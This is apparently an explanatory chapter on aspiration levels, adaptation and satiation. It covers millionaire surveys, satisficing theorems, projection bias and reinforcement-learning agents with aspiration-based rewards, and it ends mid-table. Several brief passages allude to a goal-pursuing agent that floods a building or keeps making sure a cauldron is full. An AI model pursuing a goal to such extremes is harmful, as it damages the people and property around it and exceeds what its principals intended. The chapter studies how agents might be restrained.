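Large fortunes don't appear to make people feel they have everything they need. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) uses a survey of 2,026 people in 17 countries who were worth at least $1 million. Respondents rated their happiness from 1 to 10, and those who answered below 10 said how much more wealth would raise it by one point. The researchers then asked some of them what it would take to reach a "perfect 10".

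| Increase in wealth | Needed for one more point (1,760 people) | Needed for a perfect 10 (887 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No increase would help | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 18.4% | 9.7% |
| Double | 22.3% | 23.2% |
| Five times | 9.9% | 24.5% |
| Ten times | 5.2% | 26.8% |

Just over half of those who answered the second question wanted at least five times what they had. The pattern didn't differ significantly between people worth $1 million and people worth more than $10 million, as if their goals had risen in proportion to their wealth.

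The second column of percentages excludes anyone who already rated their happiness at 9 or 10 and anyone who had just said that no increase would change it. About 12% of the whole sample named a tenfold increase. Donnelly and colleagues point out that "no increase would help" could mean either that a person has enough or that no realistic sum would make a difference.

The similarity between richer and poorer millionaires' answers is also weak evidence of a ratchet. If every doubling of wealth always added one point of happiness for everyone, someone with $1 million would need another $1 million to gain a point, and someone with $10 million would need another $10 million. Both would tick "double", although their standards hadn't changed. The survey also offered only multiples of current wealth, so nobody could answer that a fixed amount, such as $5 million, would be plenty.

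The millionaires were probably too optimistic about what money would do for them. Almost half of those who answered the first question thought they would need no more than double their wealth to be a full point happier. Yet people worth over $10 million averaged 8.03, only 0.22 points above those worth between $1 million and $1.9 million. This compares different people, so it isn't a true test, but it fits Brickman and Campbell's view that people overestimate what the next success will bring. That belief could keep someone working for a larger fortune, but it doesn't have to, and about 30% of the sample had retired.

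### How much is enough for an ideal life

Most people in the 33-country lottery study chose a limited sum for their ideal life, typically $10 million or less. If people set this limit by what they are used to, those who are better off should want more, but Bain reports that the answers didn't vary meaningfully with socioeconomic status, education or gender. This is the best evidence that many people's wants have a limit that doesn't come from adaptation. Stutzer found that in Switzerland the income people call "sufficient" does rise with their own income, but the two questions differ. A sufficient monthly income is close to a working target, while an ideal life is more like Hoppe's ideal goal.

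The limit varies between countries. In India and Russia, most people chose $1 million or less. In the United States, by contrast, most respondents said they would need roughly $100 million or more, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. National wealth doesn't explain the general pattern, since almost 40% of Indonesians chose the top prize of $100 billion, compared with fewer than 20% of people in Britain. Bain found that unlimited wants were more common among younger people, and in countries where people accept inequality more readily and put more emphasis on group life.

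He takes this to mean that people's wants are open to social influence. The American surveys that Easterlin used support this, since the share of people who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Bain connects the rise with cuts to public services, which left people more dependent on their own money. That is plausible, but many other things changed in those years, including how much people saw of the rich on television. Whatever the cause, a limit on what a person wants can depend on the society around her even if it doesn't depend on her own past.

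Answers about an imaginary prize are also easy to give, and respondents may have wanted to seem modest or picked a number in the middle because it felt reasonable. A person whose ideal was $30 million had to choose between $10 million and $100 million. Those who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use it to help others, and someone who wants to end malaria has a use for $100 billion, unlike someone who wants a comfortable retirement. But Bain notes an inconsistency, because the same people did not rank helping others any higher among their values.

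For most people, a limit of this size has little effect on daily life. On her present salary, Ana would have to work for a century to earn $10 million, even before tax. Even if she sincerely wanted no more than that, she would still go home each evening because she was tired or had a bus to catch.

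## When rising targets lead to maximization

Over a career, Ana decides many times whether to keep her job or try another. If she looks for another only when her job falls short of her target, how that target changes affects which job she ends up with. Simon had suggested that a house seller who adjusts her target can get close to the best price. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, worked out which kinds of target lead a satisficing person to the best option and which leave her with a worse one.

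### Keeping score against a target

Their decision maker faces the same choice over and over, such as where to have lunch. Each option pays a certain amount, which may vary randomly, and she doesn't know the averages or the odds. She remembers only what she chose and what she got. She gives each option a the score

U(a) = the sum of [u − H] over all the times she has chosen a,

where u is the payoff she received and H is her current aspiration level. Payoffs above H raise the score and payoffs below H lower it. An option she has never tried scores 0. She always picks the option with the highest score, so if something she has tried has a positive score, she never tries anything new. Once everything she has tried scores below zero, she does. Whenever H changes, she also judges all her past results again by the new target.

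Because the score is a total, an option's score drops a little each time it slightly disappoints her. Gilboa and Schmeidler imagine someone who recommends the best restaurant in town to a visitor but eats elsewhere herself because she was there yesterday. In their model, she chooses by the total but sets her target by the average, which she would also use to advise the visitor. Using averages for both would not guarantee the best choice, because she might never return to a good restaurant that served her badly on her first few visits.

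### Realism and ambition

A target is "realistic" in their sense if it moves towards the best average payoff so far:

H(t) = αH(t−1) + (1 − α)X(t)

X is the highest average among the options she has tried, and α is between 0 and 1. This resembles Cyert and March's averaging rule without a margin, except that the target follows her best option instead of her latest performance.

Suppose three options always yield 4, 7 and 10, α is 0.5, and her target starts at 2. If she tries the 4 first, her target rises to 3 and the option scores 4 − 3 = 1. The other two score 0, so she picks the 4 again. Her target then climbs to 3.5, 3.75 and so on, but always stays below 4, so she never has a reason to try anything else. If she had started with the 7 or the 10, she would have stayed with that instead, even though her target would still have risen every period.

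To avoid this, she also needs some ambition. She can start with a high target or raise it above her best average from time to time. The table follows the same person, but in periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on she sets her target 1 above her best average, assuming she tries the 7 before the 10.

| Period | Target | Score of the 4 | Score of the 7 | Score of the 10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
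| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 (push) | 5 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 11 | 6 | −18 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 100 (push) | 8 | −36 | −90 | 0 | 10 |
| 101 | 9 | −45 | −180 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 (push) | 11 | −63 | −360 | −900 | 4 |
| 1,004 | 10.06 | −79 | −276 | −56 | 10 |

The first push raises her target above 4, and the second raises it above 7. The third raises it to 11, and she goes back to the 4 for four periods, until her target has fallen close enough to 10. She switches because she has chosen the 10 so often that falling 1 short of the target takes 900 points off its score, while the 4 loses only 63 points because she has chosen it just nine times. After the push in period 10,000, she leaves the 10 for seven periods. By period 99,999, she has chosen the 10 about 99.9% of the time.

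Gilboa and Schmeidler prove two theorems about such people, for any finite set of options whose payoffs have a finite average and variance. The first says that if a realistic person starts with a high enough target, the share of her choices going to the option with the highest average payoff will approach 100% with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The second is about a person who is realistic except for occasional pushes of a fixed size. If the pushes never stop but their share of all periods approaches zero, then with probability 1 the share of her choices going to the best option approaches 100%, whatever the payoffs and her starting target.

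The second theorem is stronger because nobody knows in advance how high a starting target has to be. In the example, a starting target of 20 is high enough. Each option disappoints her at first, so she tries all three while her target falls towards 10. A starting target of 6 may be too low. If she tries the 4 and then the 7, her target goes from 6 to 5 and back to 6, and she settles for the 7.

Gilboa and Schmeidler compare the pushes to the random jolts in simulated annealing, a computer search method. The jolts keep the search from ending at the first solution that is better than its neighbors.

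### Targets that stay too high

A person with an ambitious but unrealistic target doesn't settle on the best option either. In *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, Gilboa and Schmeidler show that if the target stays fixed above every payoff, she keeps switching and chooses each option in inverse proportion to how far it falls short. With a fixed target of 13, options that pay 4, 7 and 10 fall short by 9, 6 and 3, so she chooses them about 18%, 27% and 55% of the time, for an average payoff of 8.1. With a target of 1,000, all three seem almost equally bad, and she does about as well as if she chose at random.

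Pushing the target up too often has a similar effect. If she set her target 1 above her best average in every period, it would stay at 11 once she had tried every option, and she would choose the best option, which averages 10, only 72% of the time.

Guerdjikova (2004), in *Case-Based Decision Theory and Financial Markets*, studied investors who set their target at the highest payoff they have received. Suppose each option pays 3 more or 3 less than before, with equal odds. The target then climbs to 13 and stays there, so the investor picks the best option only 55% of the time, as with the fixed target of 13. Guerdjikova compares such investors to real ones who lower their returns by trading too often. She also shows that the best fixed target lies between the average payoffs of the best and second-best options. In this example, any target between 7 and 10 would make the investor abandon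 the two worse options and keep the best, but the investor would need to know roughly what the options pay to choose such a target.

A target that only rises therefore makes a person restless but not a maximizer. To maximize, she has to be dissatisfied often enough to search for alternatives, and her target has to fall again so that she stays with the best one she finds.

The scores are a poor guide to how she feels. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's example, someone who listens to *Don Giovanni* three times as often as *Turandot* behaves as if both operas fall short of a target, though she may love both and just enjoy variety. Someone who still has headaches but has bought the same headache pills for years counts as satisfied in the model because she has stopped looking for others.

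### What the theorems leave open

A person can choose the highest payoff without wanting ever more of something. Suppose the payoffs of 4, 7 and 10 measure how much Ana likes working 60, 20 and 40 hours a week. Occasional pushes then lead her to a 40-hour week and keep her there. If the payoff is instead her salary, and the longest week pays best, the same pushes lead her to work 60 hours. The pushes remove the restraint that comes from settling early, but they don't remove any satiation built into the payoffs.

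The theorems also describe what happens in the long run, which may be too long to matter. The person in the table doesn't try the best option until period 100, and averages only 6.7 before then. If each period were a year in a job, she would retire without finding it. Earlier pushes would help, but the theorems don't limit how long finding the best option can take. The only drawback of trying a new option in the model is a possible poor payoff, whereas changing jobs may also mean moving house or losing seniority.

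Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof also requires that the options and their odds never change. But they designed their theory of decisions mainly for unfamiliar situations, where there is little point in experimenting because the knowledge would soon be out of date.

The first theorem also depends on how people remember disappointments. It fails if a person keeps her original verdicts instead of judging old results by her new target, because a very high starting target can then make her reject the best option permanently. The second theorem still holds, because later pushes repeatedly make her dissatisfied with every option.

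Finally, the number of options has to be finite. With infinitely many, a dissatisfied person can always find an untried one, which scores 0, so she may keep trying new ones forever. Gilboa and Schmeidler thought that similarities between options would usually solve this. For instance, a shop that has charged $20 for something has a good idea of what would happen at $20.01. They expected a similar theorem to hold if experience with one option also counted, to a lesser degree, towards options like it.

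### How similar options can push choices to extremes

*Case-based learning with different similarity functions* (Guerdjikova, 2008) showed that this expectation does not always hold, because the outcome depends on how fast similarity falls as options get further apart. If the similarity function is concave, meaning similarity falls slowly at first and then faster, people end up choosing only corner options, those at the extremes of the range. An earlier version, *A note on case-based optimization with a non-degenerate similarity function* (Guerdjikova, 2004), specifies that they choose the best of the corners.

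For example, suppose an investor can put any share of her savings into stocks and the rest into bonds. She has tried all stocks and all bonds once each, and both fell short of her target by 1. The similarity between two portfolios is 1 − d², where d is the difference in their share of stocks. The two extremes have a similarity of 0 to each other, so each scores −1. An equal split has a similarity of 0.75 to both, so it gets −0.75 from each and scores −1.5 before she has tried it. She therefore goes back to one of the extremes, even if the equal split would have suited her best.

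This happens with any concave similarity function as long as every result disappoints her. Each disappointment lowers the scores of nearby options in proportion to their similarity to the option she tried, and adding up these penalties gives a curve that is highest at one of its ends. If similarity instead falls quickly at first, for example as (1 − d)², the even split loses only 0.25 for each disappointment. Its score of −0.5 beats both extremes, so she tries it.

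Guerdjikova found that adding such convex regions to the similarity function and changing the rule for adjusting the target brings choices back near the optimum. If the function is convex enough, choices come as close to the optimum as one likes. Guerdjikova also found, in *Preference for diversification with similarity considerations*, that people with concave similarity and fairly high targets fail to diversify even if their utility is concave, although concave utility ordinarily makes people prefer a mixture.

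These people go to extremes because their disappointments count most heavily against moderate options, which resemble everything they have tried. The agent that floods the building, by contrast, chooses an extreme because it scores best on the stated goal. High targets could therefore produce extreme behavior even where extremes give poor results. How often this happens depends on how people or machines generalize from one option to another, which the theorem takes as given.

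### Planning around adaptation

Everyone in these models responds to the current target without planning for how it will change. Economists have also studied people who foresee that they will get used to things. *Healthy Habits* (Rabin, 2011) gives the usual definition of habit formation, in which a person gets more value from an extra unit of something today if she has consumed more of it in the past. The habit is harmful if past consumption also makes her worse off overall.

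Suppose a woman has 120 to spend over two years, in thousands of dollars, and gets used to half of what she spends in the first year. Her total utility is

ln(c₁) + ln(c₂ − 0.5c₁),

where c₁ and c₂ are her spending in each year. If she didn't adapt, she would do best to spend 60 and 60. Since she does, that plan makes the second year feel like 30. To find the best plan, substitute c₂ = 120 − c₁, so that the second term becomes ln(120 − 1.5c₁). The total is highest when 1/c₁ = 1.5/(120 − 1.5c₁), which gives c₁ = 40 and c₂ = 80. The second year then feels like 60.

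Because she adapts, for each dollar she spends in the first year she has to spend another 50 cents in the second to feel the same as before. She therefore postpones some of her spending.

She still spends exactly 120. Adaptation doesn't give her a reason to earn more, because an extra thousand dollars over the two years is worth 2/120, or 1/60, to her whether she adapts or not. This exact result depends on logarithmic utility. If the value of an extra dollar falls faster, as in Layard and colleagues' estimate of 1.26, the same adaptation makes an extra dollar about 5% or 6% more valuable. She then has slightly more reason to earn, but she doesn't escalate endlessly like someone who needs a raise every January.

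Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, analyze a longer version of this problem. A person divides a fixed sum over many periods, and her "habit stock", the level of spending she is used to, adjusts to her spending by the same rule as the adaptation level. If she plans correctly, then once her spending at least matches her habit stock, it rises in every later period so that she always spends a little more than she is used to. But if she starts out used to far more than she can afford, like someone who has lost a fortune, her best plan may be to cut her spending gradually.

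### Underestimating one's own adaptation

People don't seem to foresee their adaptation fully. Loewenstein and his coauthors call the error projection bias. People usually know in which direction their tastes will change, but they underestimate by how much. In the simplest version of the model,

predicted utility = (1 − b) × true future utility + b × utility with today's tastes.

A person with b at 0 predicts her future tastes correctly, while one with b at 1 expects them not to change. In the two-year example, with b at 0.5, the woman spends about 46 in the first year and leaves 74 for the second. With b at 1, she spends 60 each year, as if she didn't adapt.

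In the second year, this last woman has $60,000 but is used to $30,000. She enjoys her money less than she expected, and she also wants more of it. An extra thousand dollars is worth 1/30 to her instead of the 1/60 she predicted. Suppose she can do evening work whose burden is 1/40 for every thousand dollars it pays. She had planned to turn it down, but now she takes it and earns another $10,000. The woman who foresaw her adaptation and spent $40,000 in the first year and $80,000 in the second still values an extra thousand at 1/60, so she turns the work down.

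The extra work therefore comes from misjudging adaptation. Loewenstein and colleagues prove a more general version for three periods, in which a person gets used to spending more and comes to value income more than she expected. They suggest she might keep postponing retirement, and show that, under plausible assumptions about utility, she repeatedly saves less than she planned. An earlier version of *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* uses the bias to help explain why people pursue a high standard of living to excess. The 2003 version is more careful, because people may also get used to leisure, which would make them less willing to give it up. It also cites evidence that people predict their retirement dates fairly accurately.

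The lasting drop in lottery winners' earnings is another reason to doubt that unforeseen adaptation makes people work much more.

The evidence for the bias itself is better. In one study, people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later, with and without a transplant. Those who got one later reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who didn't reported a higher one. This is stronger evidence than the common finding that healthy people expect dialysis to be worse than patients say it is, because the same people made the predictions and reported the results.

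Another experiment used hunger, which everyone has plenty of practice predicting. Office workers chose a snack for the following week, to be delivered either late in the afternoon, when they would be hungry, or just after lunch. Among those choosing for the late afternoon, 78% picked an unhealthy snack if they were hungry when they chose, and 56% if they had just eaten. Among those choosing for after lunch, the figures were 42% and 26%. People took their future hunger into account, but their present hunger also influenced them. This fits the model well, though predicting which snack one will want is very different from making predictions about one's standard of living.

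Smoking is a closer example of escalating wants. Of American high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15% thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42% were smoking five years later. Some of these students may have understood the craving but overestimated their willpower, as Loewenstein and his coauthors acknowledge.

Rabin describes how an addict can get less and less pleasure from a drug and still keep taking it, because going without becomes more and more painful. Berridge's experiments found that wanting and liking can separate in the brain, but this model produces a similar pattern in someone who cares only about how she feels. Economists tested whether addiction might be fully rational by checking whether smokers respond to tax increases announced in advance. Smokers do respond, but as Rabin points out, this shows only that they aren't completely blind to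 the future. In the model, it rules out b = 1 but not lower values.

Habit formation is harder to find in ordinary spending. In 2000, Karen Dynan looked for it in American households' food purchases and found no evidence of it. Loewenstein and his coauthors reply that people who form habits without foreseeing them wouldn't plan rising spending, so the usual tests would miss the habits. That is possible, but a theory that explains missing evidence needs some other prediction that could fail. They predict that people whose wealth is growing will save less than they planned, and people whose wealth is shrinking will save more. Simple impatience would make both groups save too little.

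### When a moving target restrains

Among people who never foresee how their targets will move, the most restrained are those whose target rises toward what they already have but never passes it, and is never pushed higher by anything else. Such a person stops at the first acceptable option, even when a much better one is available. This restraint is fragile, though. If trying another job is easy and the better jobs stay open, a friend who mentions her own salary once every few years could be enough to undo it. A fixed target, which some proposed designs for AI systems use, holds up better, but only if at least one option exceeds it. If the target is higher than any option can deliver, the search never ends.

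When a person's target lags behind her gains, as the taxi drivers' target does after a lucky hour, it restrains her only until it catches up. After that, only satiation or the burden of effort can stop her.

If a person plans for how her life will feel, adaptation by itself is mostly a reason to put off raising her standard of living. She might rent a small flat at 25 so that an ordinary one delights her at 40. Adaptation becomes a reason to earn much more than she intended mainly when she didn't expect it and has already moved into a large flat.

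## Why learning agents benefit from a moving baseline

Someone who never got used to anything could move into a large flat at 25 and enjoy it for life, but adaptation takes that pleasure away. Economists and computer scientists have proposed that people adapt because a creature that judges its results against a moving baseline chooses better, or learns faster, than one with a fixed standard. Their models also specify what the creature does once the feeling has faded, which surveys of happiness rarely show.

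### A scale with a limited range

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring instrument that people use to rank their options. They ask which instrument evolution would favor if people who obtained more of something, such as food, had more descendants. The instrument has two flaws. Happiness has a maximum and a minimum because brains are finite, and people can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small.

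Suppose, with invented numbers, that happiness runs from 0 to 100 and a gatherer doesn't notice differences smaller than 5. If her scale covers 0 to 1,000 berries a day, 5 points correspond to 50 berries, so a valley that yields 530 feels no better than one that yields 500. If the scale covers only 450 to 550 berries, the better valley feels 30 points better. But after a wet spring the valleys yield 800 and 830, and both score 100. She can tell them apart on the narrow scale only if it moves up with the harvest.

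In a 2005 draft, Rayo and Becker prove that the best instrument is the narrowest possible one, a single step. The person feels fully happy if her result reaches a benchmark and not at all happy otherwise. If she can notice very small differences, the benchmark lies at the result she can expect from her best option. Say the best valley yields 100 berries on average, the second-best yields 98, and luck adds or subtracts about 10. With a benchmark of 100, she has a 50% chance of happiness in the best valley and 42% in the other. With a benchmark of 130, both chances are below 0.2%, and with a benchmark of 70, both are above 99%, so in either case she can hardly tell the valleys apart. (If extreme feelings are costly to the body, the step becomes a smoother S-shaped curve.)

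The benchmark should use whatever information helps to predict the result. If good conditions tend to last, yesterday's harvest is a good forecast of today's, and the person gets used to what she has. If her neighbors share her weather, their harvests show how good the conditions were, and she compares herself with them. In one simple case that combines the two,

benchmark = her last result + the change in her neighbors' average result.

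If she and her neighbors all gathered 100 berries yesterday and the neighbors gather 120 today, her benchmark is 120, and gathering 100 again disappoints her. If they gather 120 again tomorrow, her benchmark falls back to 100 because she has got used to their success. A neighbor who has always been rich therefore bothers her less than one who has just become rich. Under Cyert and March's rule, by contrast, the neighbors would keep raising her target for as long as they stayed ahead.

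In this model, adaptation doesn't make anyone want more. If the gatherer could notice every difference, however small, she would make the same choices on any scale, fixed or moving, where more berries never felt worse and sometimes felt better. The moving benchmark only keeps her from mistaking the second-best valley for the best. She always wants more berries because Rayo and Becker assume that evolution favors more output.

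They also notice a complication if she foresees her own adaptation. If the benchmark follows her past results, she might gain by making less effort this year so that next year's results feel better, like a worker who hides how fast she can work from a boss who sets quotas. She has no reason to hold back if the benchmark follows what she could have achieved.

The theory's main weakness is that it predicts too much adaptation. It assumes the benchmark is the best available forecast, so only luck can make a person happy or unhappy, and her average happiness is the same in good times and bad. This is hard to reconcile with the low satisfaction of people who remain unemployed. The theory explains why some adaptation evolved more convincingly than it explains how far adaptation goes.

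### Looking for food on a grid

A moving baseline may also help an agent that perceives everything perfectly but doesn't yet know its surroundings. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated reinforcement learning agents whose reward was a weighted sum of three parts:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the reward for the task itself, Q is the value the agent currently expects from its action, and ρ is an aspiration level that the researchers set. The second part compares the reward with the agent's expectations, and the third compares it with the aspiration. The agents learned from f, but the researchers scored them on r alone. They tried 1,330 combinations of weights in 100 versions of each world and reported the best agent of each type.

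The basic world is a seven-by-seven grid with walls, a few traps and food in one corner. The agent starts in the opposite corner and gets 1 point for every step it spends on the food. In the second version, the food moves to another corner every 1,250 steps. In the third, the agent is moved to a random square whenever it reaches the food. The agents ran for 2,500 steps in the first version, 5,000 in the second and 12,500 in the third, so the scores below are comparable only within a row.

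| World | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Agent moves after finding food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |

Dubey and colleagues explain the advantage with a corridor of four squares, with food on the last one. Every square starts with a value of 0, and the aspiration level is 0.95. The comparing agent gets 0 on the first square, which is 0.95 below its aspiration, so the square's value becomes negative. The second square still has a value of 0, so the agent moves there. The same thing happens on each empty square until the agent reaches the food, where it gets 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 per step and stays. The standard agent gets 0 on each empty square, so the values of those squares stay at 0. From the second square it is as likely to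 go back as forward, so it finds the food only by moving at random.

The comparing agent also gives up sooner when the food disappears. With rewards discounted by 1% per step, the standard agent eventually values the food square at 100, the total it expects to earn there. The comparing agent values it at 5, and an agent that uses both expectation and comparison values it at about 1. After the food disappears, the standard agent gets 0 per step and lowers its estimate slowly from 100. The comparing agent starts from 5 and gets −0.95 per step. The agent that uses both gets about −2 on its first step without food and leaves soonest.

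A fixed aspiration level changes how the agent searches without changing what is best for it. Daswani and Leike (2015) point out in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best course of action. Subtracting 0.95 from every reward lowers the long-run value of every action by 0.95/0.01, or 95, so their ranking stays the same. A standard agent would therefore behave exactly like the comparing one if it started out expecting 95 from everything it hadn't tried. In other words, dissatisfaction with familiar options has the same effect as optimism about untried ones. Dubey and colleagues tested optimistic starting values and concluded that they can't replace comparison, but the calculation above implies that high enough values can when the aspiration level is fixed.

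### Aspirations that are too high or too low

An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 gets a reward of 0.1 on every empty square. It keeps returning to these squares and will probably never find the food, like Gilboa and Schmeidler's satisficer who settled for the first acceptable option. An agent whose aspiration level is too high gets a very negative reward on every square it visits, including those on the way to the food, and may learn a poor route.

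In the worlds where the food stayed in one place, the best aspiration level was close to what the agent could get. When the agent could stay on the food, the best level was 0.9, and the agent averaged 0.84 points per step. When the agent had to find the food again each time, the best level was 0.05, and it averaged 0.06. This resembles Rayo and Becker's benchmark, although the reason is different.

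An aspiration that helps an agent at first can also become too high later. In a larger grid, where food was harder to reach, some comparing agents began to avoid it. Reaching the food sent them back to the start, which had a very low value because they had been disappointed there so often. From the square next to the food, one agent had learned a route of three steps instead of one. Adding the expectation part prevented this. An agent that expects a very bad result and gets 0 is pleasantly surprised, which keeps the value of the starting square from falling too far. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life also helped.

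Dubey and colleagues also tested changing aspirations in a simpler task, with ten slot machines and 5,000 plays. The best machine paid 1 on average. An agent with a fixed aspiration of 3.5 collected 4,649, against 4,384 for the standard agent, and one whose aspiration rose from 2 to 3.5 over the first 200 plays collected 4,796. But UCB, a method that gives a bonus to machines the agent has rarely tried, collected 4,876 without any aspiration level. A designer can therefore get an agent to explore without making it dissatisfied. When the machines were almost equally good, comparing rewards with an aspiration didn't help, and the comparing agent's own reward averaged about −2.5 per play.

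Endlessly rising aspirations helped in only one of these tests, in which every machine's average payoff drifted at random throughout the agent's life. The best schedule started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 after every play, reaching 26.5 by the end. The agent using it collected 34,609 points, about 7% more than the standard agent, while an agent with a fixed aspiration of 5 did worst. The agent with rising aspirations averaged only about 7 points per play, so its own reward f kept falling as its aspiration rose, which Dubey and colleagues compare to wanting without liking. The rising aspiration kept the agent looking for a better machine, which helped because the best machine kept changing. When the machines' average payoffs stayed the same, the best schedule stopped rising after 200 plays.

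These results support the idea that dissatisfaction can help an agent learn. They are less informative about whether dissatisfaction overrides a sense of having enough, because no agent could have enough when the thousandth step on the food earned as much reward as the first. Dubey and colleagues also chose the aspiration levels by searching for the ones that worked best, and they warn against generalizing from such simple worlds.

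### Happiness and recent surprises

There is some evidence that people's feelings depend on expectations in a similar way. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people in a brain scanner to make 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. Participants rated their current happiness after every two or three choices. Their money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not grow. It averaged 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could be due to chance.

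The team could predict the ups and downs in between fairly well with this equation:

happiness = w₀ + w₁ × certain rewards + w₂ × expected values of gambles + w₃ × prediction errors

Each term is a sum over past choices, with older choices weighted less. For the average person, an event lost 39% of its influence with each further choice, so £1 won five choices ago had about 8% of the effect of £1 won just now.

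The same £2 can therefore feel different depending on how someone gets it. Daswani and Leike give the weights as 0.52 for certain rewards, 0.35 for expected values and 0.8 for prediction errors. A certain £2 then adds 1.04 to happiness. Winning £2 on a gamble worth £1 on average adds 0.35 for the prospect and 0.8 for the surprise, or 1.15 in total. Winning it on a gamble worth nothing on average adds 1.6. Surprise has the largest weight, but people also enjoyed certain money and the prospect of a good gamble.

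The pattern also appeared among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones, and a 2021 replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly confirmed the results, according to FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in a catalog of replications. The phone data are weaker support than the number of players suggests, because when Daswani and Leike reanalyzed them, predictions from the rewards alone correlated with people's happiness almost as well as predictions from the full equation (0.59 against 0.60). The average gamble paid close to nothing, so a good result was nearly always better than expected too.

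In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) separated learning from reward with a short game in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Players' happiness depended on the prediction errors that helped them learn which option was more likely to win. They also pursued larger rewards, even though reward size made no measurable difference to how happy they felt.

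All this happened within minutes and for a few pounds, so it can't show how long the pleasure of a raise lasts. But if feelings did follow prediction errors alone, complete adaptation would be unavoidable. Daswani and Leike define an agent's happiness as its prediction error, leaving aside whether it feels anything, and prove that this averages zero for an agent that knows its world. Such an agent's predictions are right on average, so good and bad luck cancel out even though it keeps collecting rewards.

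### Losing interest in a mastered goal

An agent that pursued the surprise itself would behave very differently. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes such a design as an answer to the question of how an agent could choose its own goals. In his main example, a goal is a situation to reach, such as the end of a maze, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when it is there. If it ranked goals by value alone, it would keep choosing the nearest one it could achieve and never attempt anything else. Gershman's agent ranks them by the total prediction error it can expect on the way:

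U = V − V̂

V is the total discounted reward the agent will get if it pursues the goal, and V̂ is its prediction of V. The formula comes from adding up the prediction errors from each step. Each new prediction counts positively in one step and negatively in the next, so only the rewards and the first prediction remain. This works only if the agent's predictions stay fixed, or nearly fixed, while it adds up the errors.

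With some invented values, the agent's choice among four mazes looks like this:

| Maze | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Learnable, but the agent expects little | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| No way through, as the agent knows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harder than the agent thinks | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The agent chooses the second maze. As it learns the way, V̂ rises towards V, U falls to zero, and it has no reason to run the maze again. Gershman calls this "quenching". An agent that maximized value would instead stay at the exit forever or keep repeating its victory.

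Quenching would give the agent less reason to keep making sure the cauldron is full. If it is already 99.9% sure, it can gain at most 0.001 by making sure, and almost any goal it hasn't mastered offers more. But it would then start on one of those goals. Gershman wants the agent to keep choosing goals it can't yet achieve so that it never stops learning. With an unlimited supply of learnable goals, it would keep pursuing new ones forever. If it runs out of them, U is zero for every goal and the formula gives it no reason to prefer one to another.

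The design also doesn't restrain the agent while it pursues a goal. With V̂ fixed, the agent gets the highest U by getting the highest V, so it pursues its current goal as efficiently as any maximizer. Gershman sees the same combination of arbitrary goals and efficient pursuit in people. In an experiment by Chu and Schulz, when an adult told young children to fetch a pencil from a wall, they mostly took one within easy reach, but when the adult suggested making a game of it, they tended to jump for a higher one. Adults can be just as persistent, as with Bruce Masters, who held the record for visiting the most pubs, with 46,495.

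In a second version of the design, the agent also cares about value itself:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Once the agent predicts perfectly, this equals αV. With α at 0.1, a mastered maze worth 0.9 still counts for 0.09, which is less than a new maze offers. After the agent has mastered everything, it goes back to choosing whatever has the highest value, so in this version losing interest only postpones maximization.

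Gershman has not yet turned the idea into a practical algorithm. One difficulty is that the agent has to foresee which goals will go better than it predicts, but if it knew exactly how much better, it would correct the prediction. It might estimate the difference from how fast it improved at similar goals.

The evidence that people work this way is mixed. Gershman cites the small 1978 study of lottery winners and the results of Rutledge's team, but both concern how people feel rather than which goals they choose. More relevant studies of choice show that people often prefer payments that rise over time, even if the total is lower, and tend to pick tasks at which they are improving. Both findings are consistent with seeking positive surprises, but people may have other reasons, such as wanting to avoid a future pay cut.

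Animal research provides a simpler example of interest that fades and comes back. Animals will work to switch on a light, but they respond less and less within a session, even though they can't get full on light. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) conclude in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* that repetition alone makes rewards somewhat less effective. Changing the reward should restore the response, and with food it does. People whose effort for one food has slowed speed up again when a new one is available. In one study, people also ate more while watching television. Like quenching, this kind of habituation makes an agent move on, but it would hardly reduce how much anyone ate if there were enough different foods.

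### A fixed set point

Drinking when thirsty is different, because after enough water an animal doesn't want another drink in a different cup. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, model this with a homeostatic objective, a goal of keeping a quantity near a fixed target so that too much is as bad as too little. The animal's drive is its distance from its targets, or set points:

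D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H is the animal's internal state, hᵢ is its current level of something such as water or body heat, h*ᵢ is the set point for it, and n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. The reward for an outcome that changes the internal state by K is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose water is the only need, n is 4 and m is 2, so the drive is the square of the distance. An animal that is 10 units short takes drinks of 4 units each.

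| Drink | Before | After | Reward |
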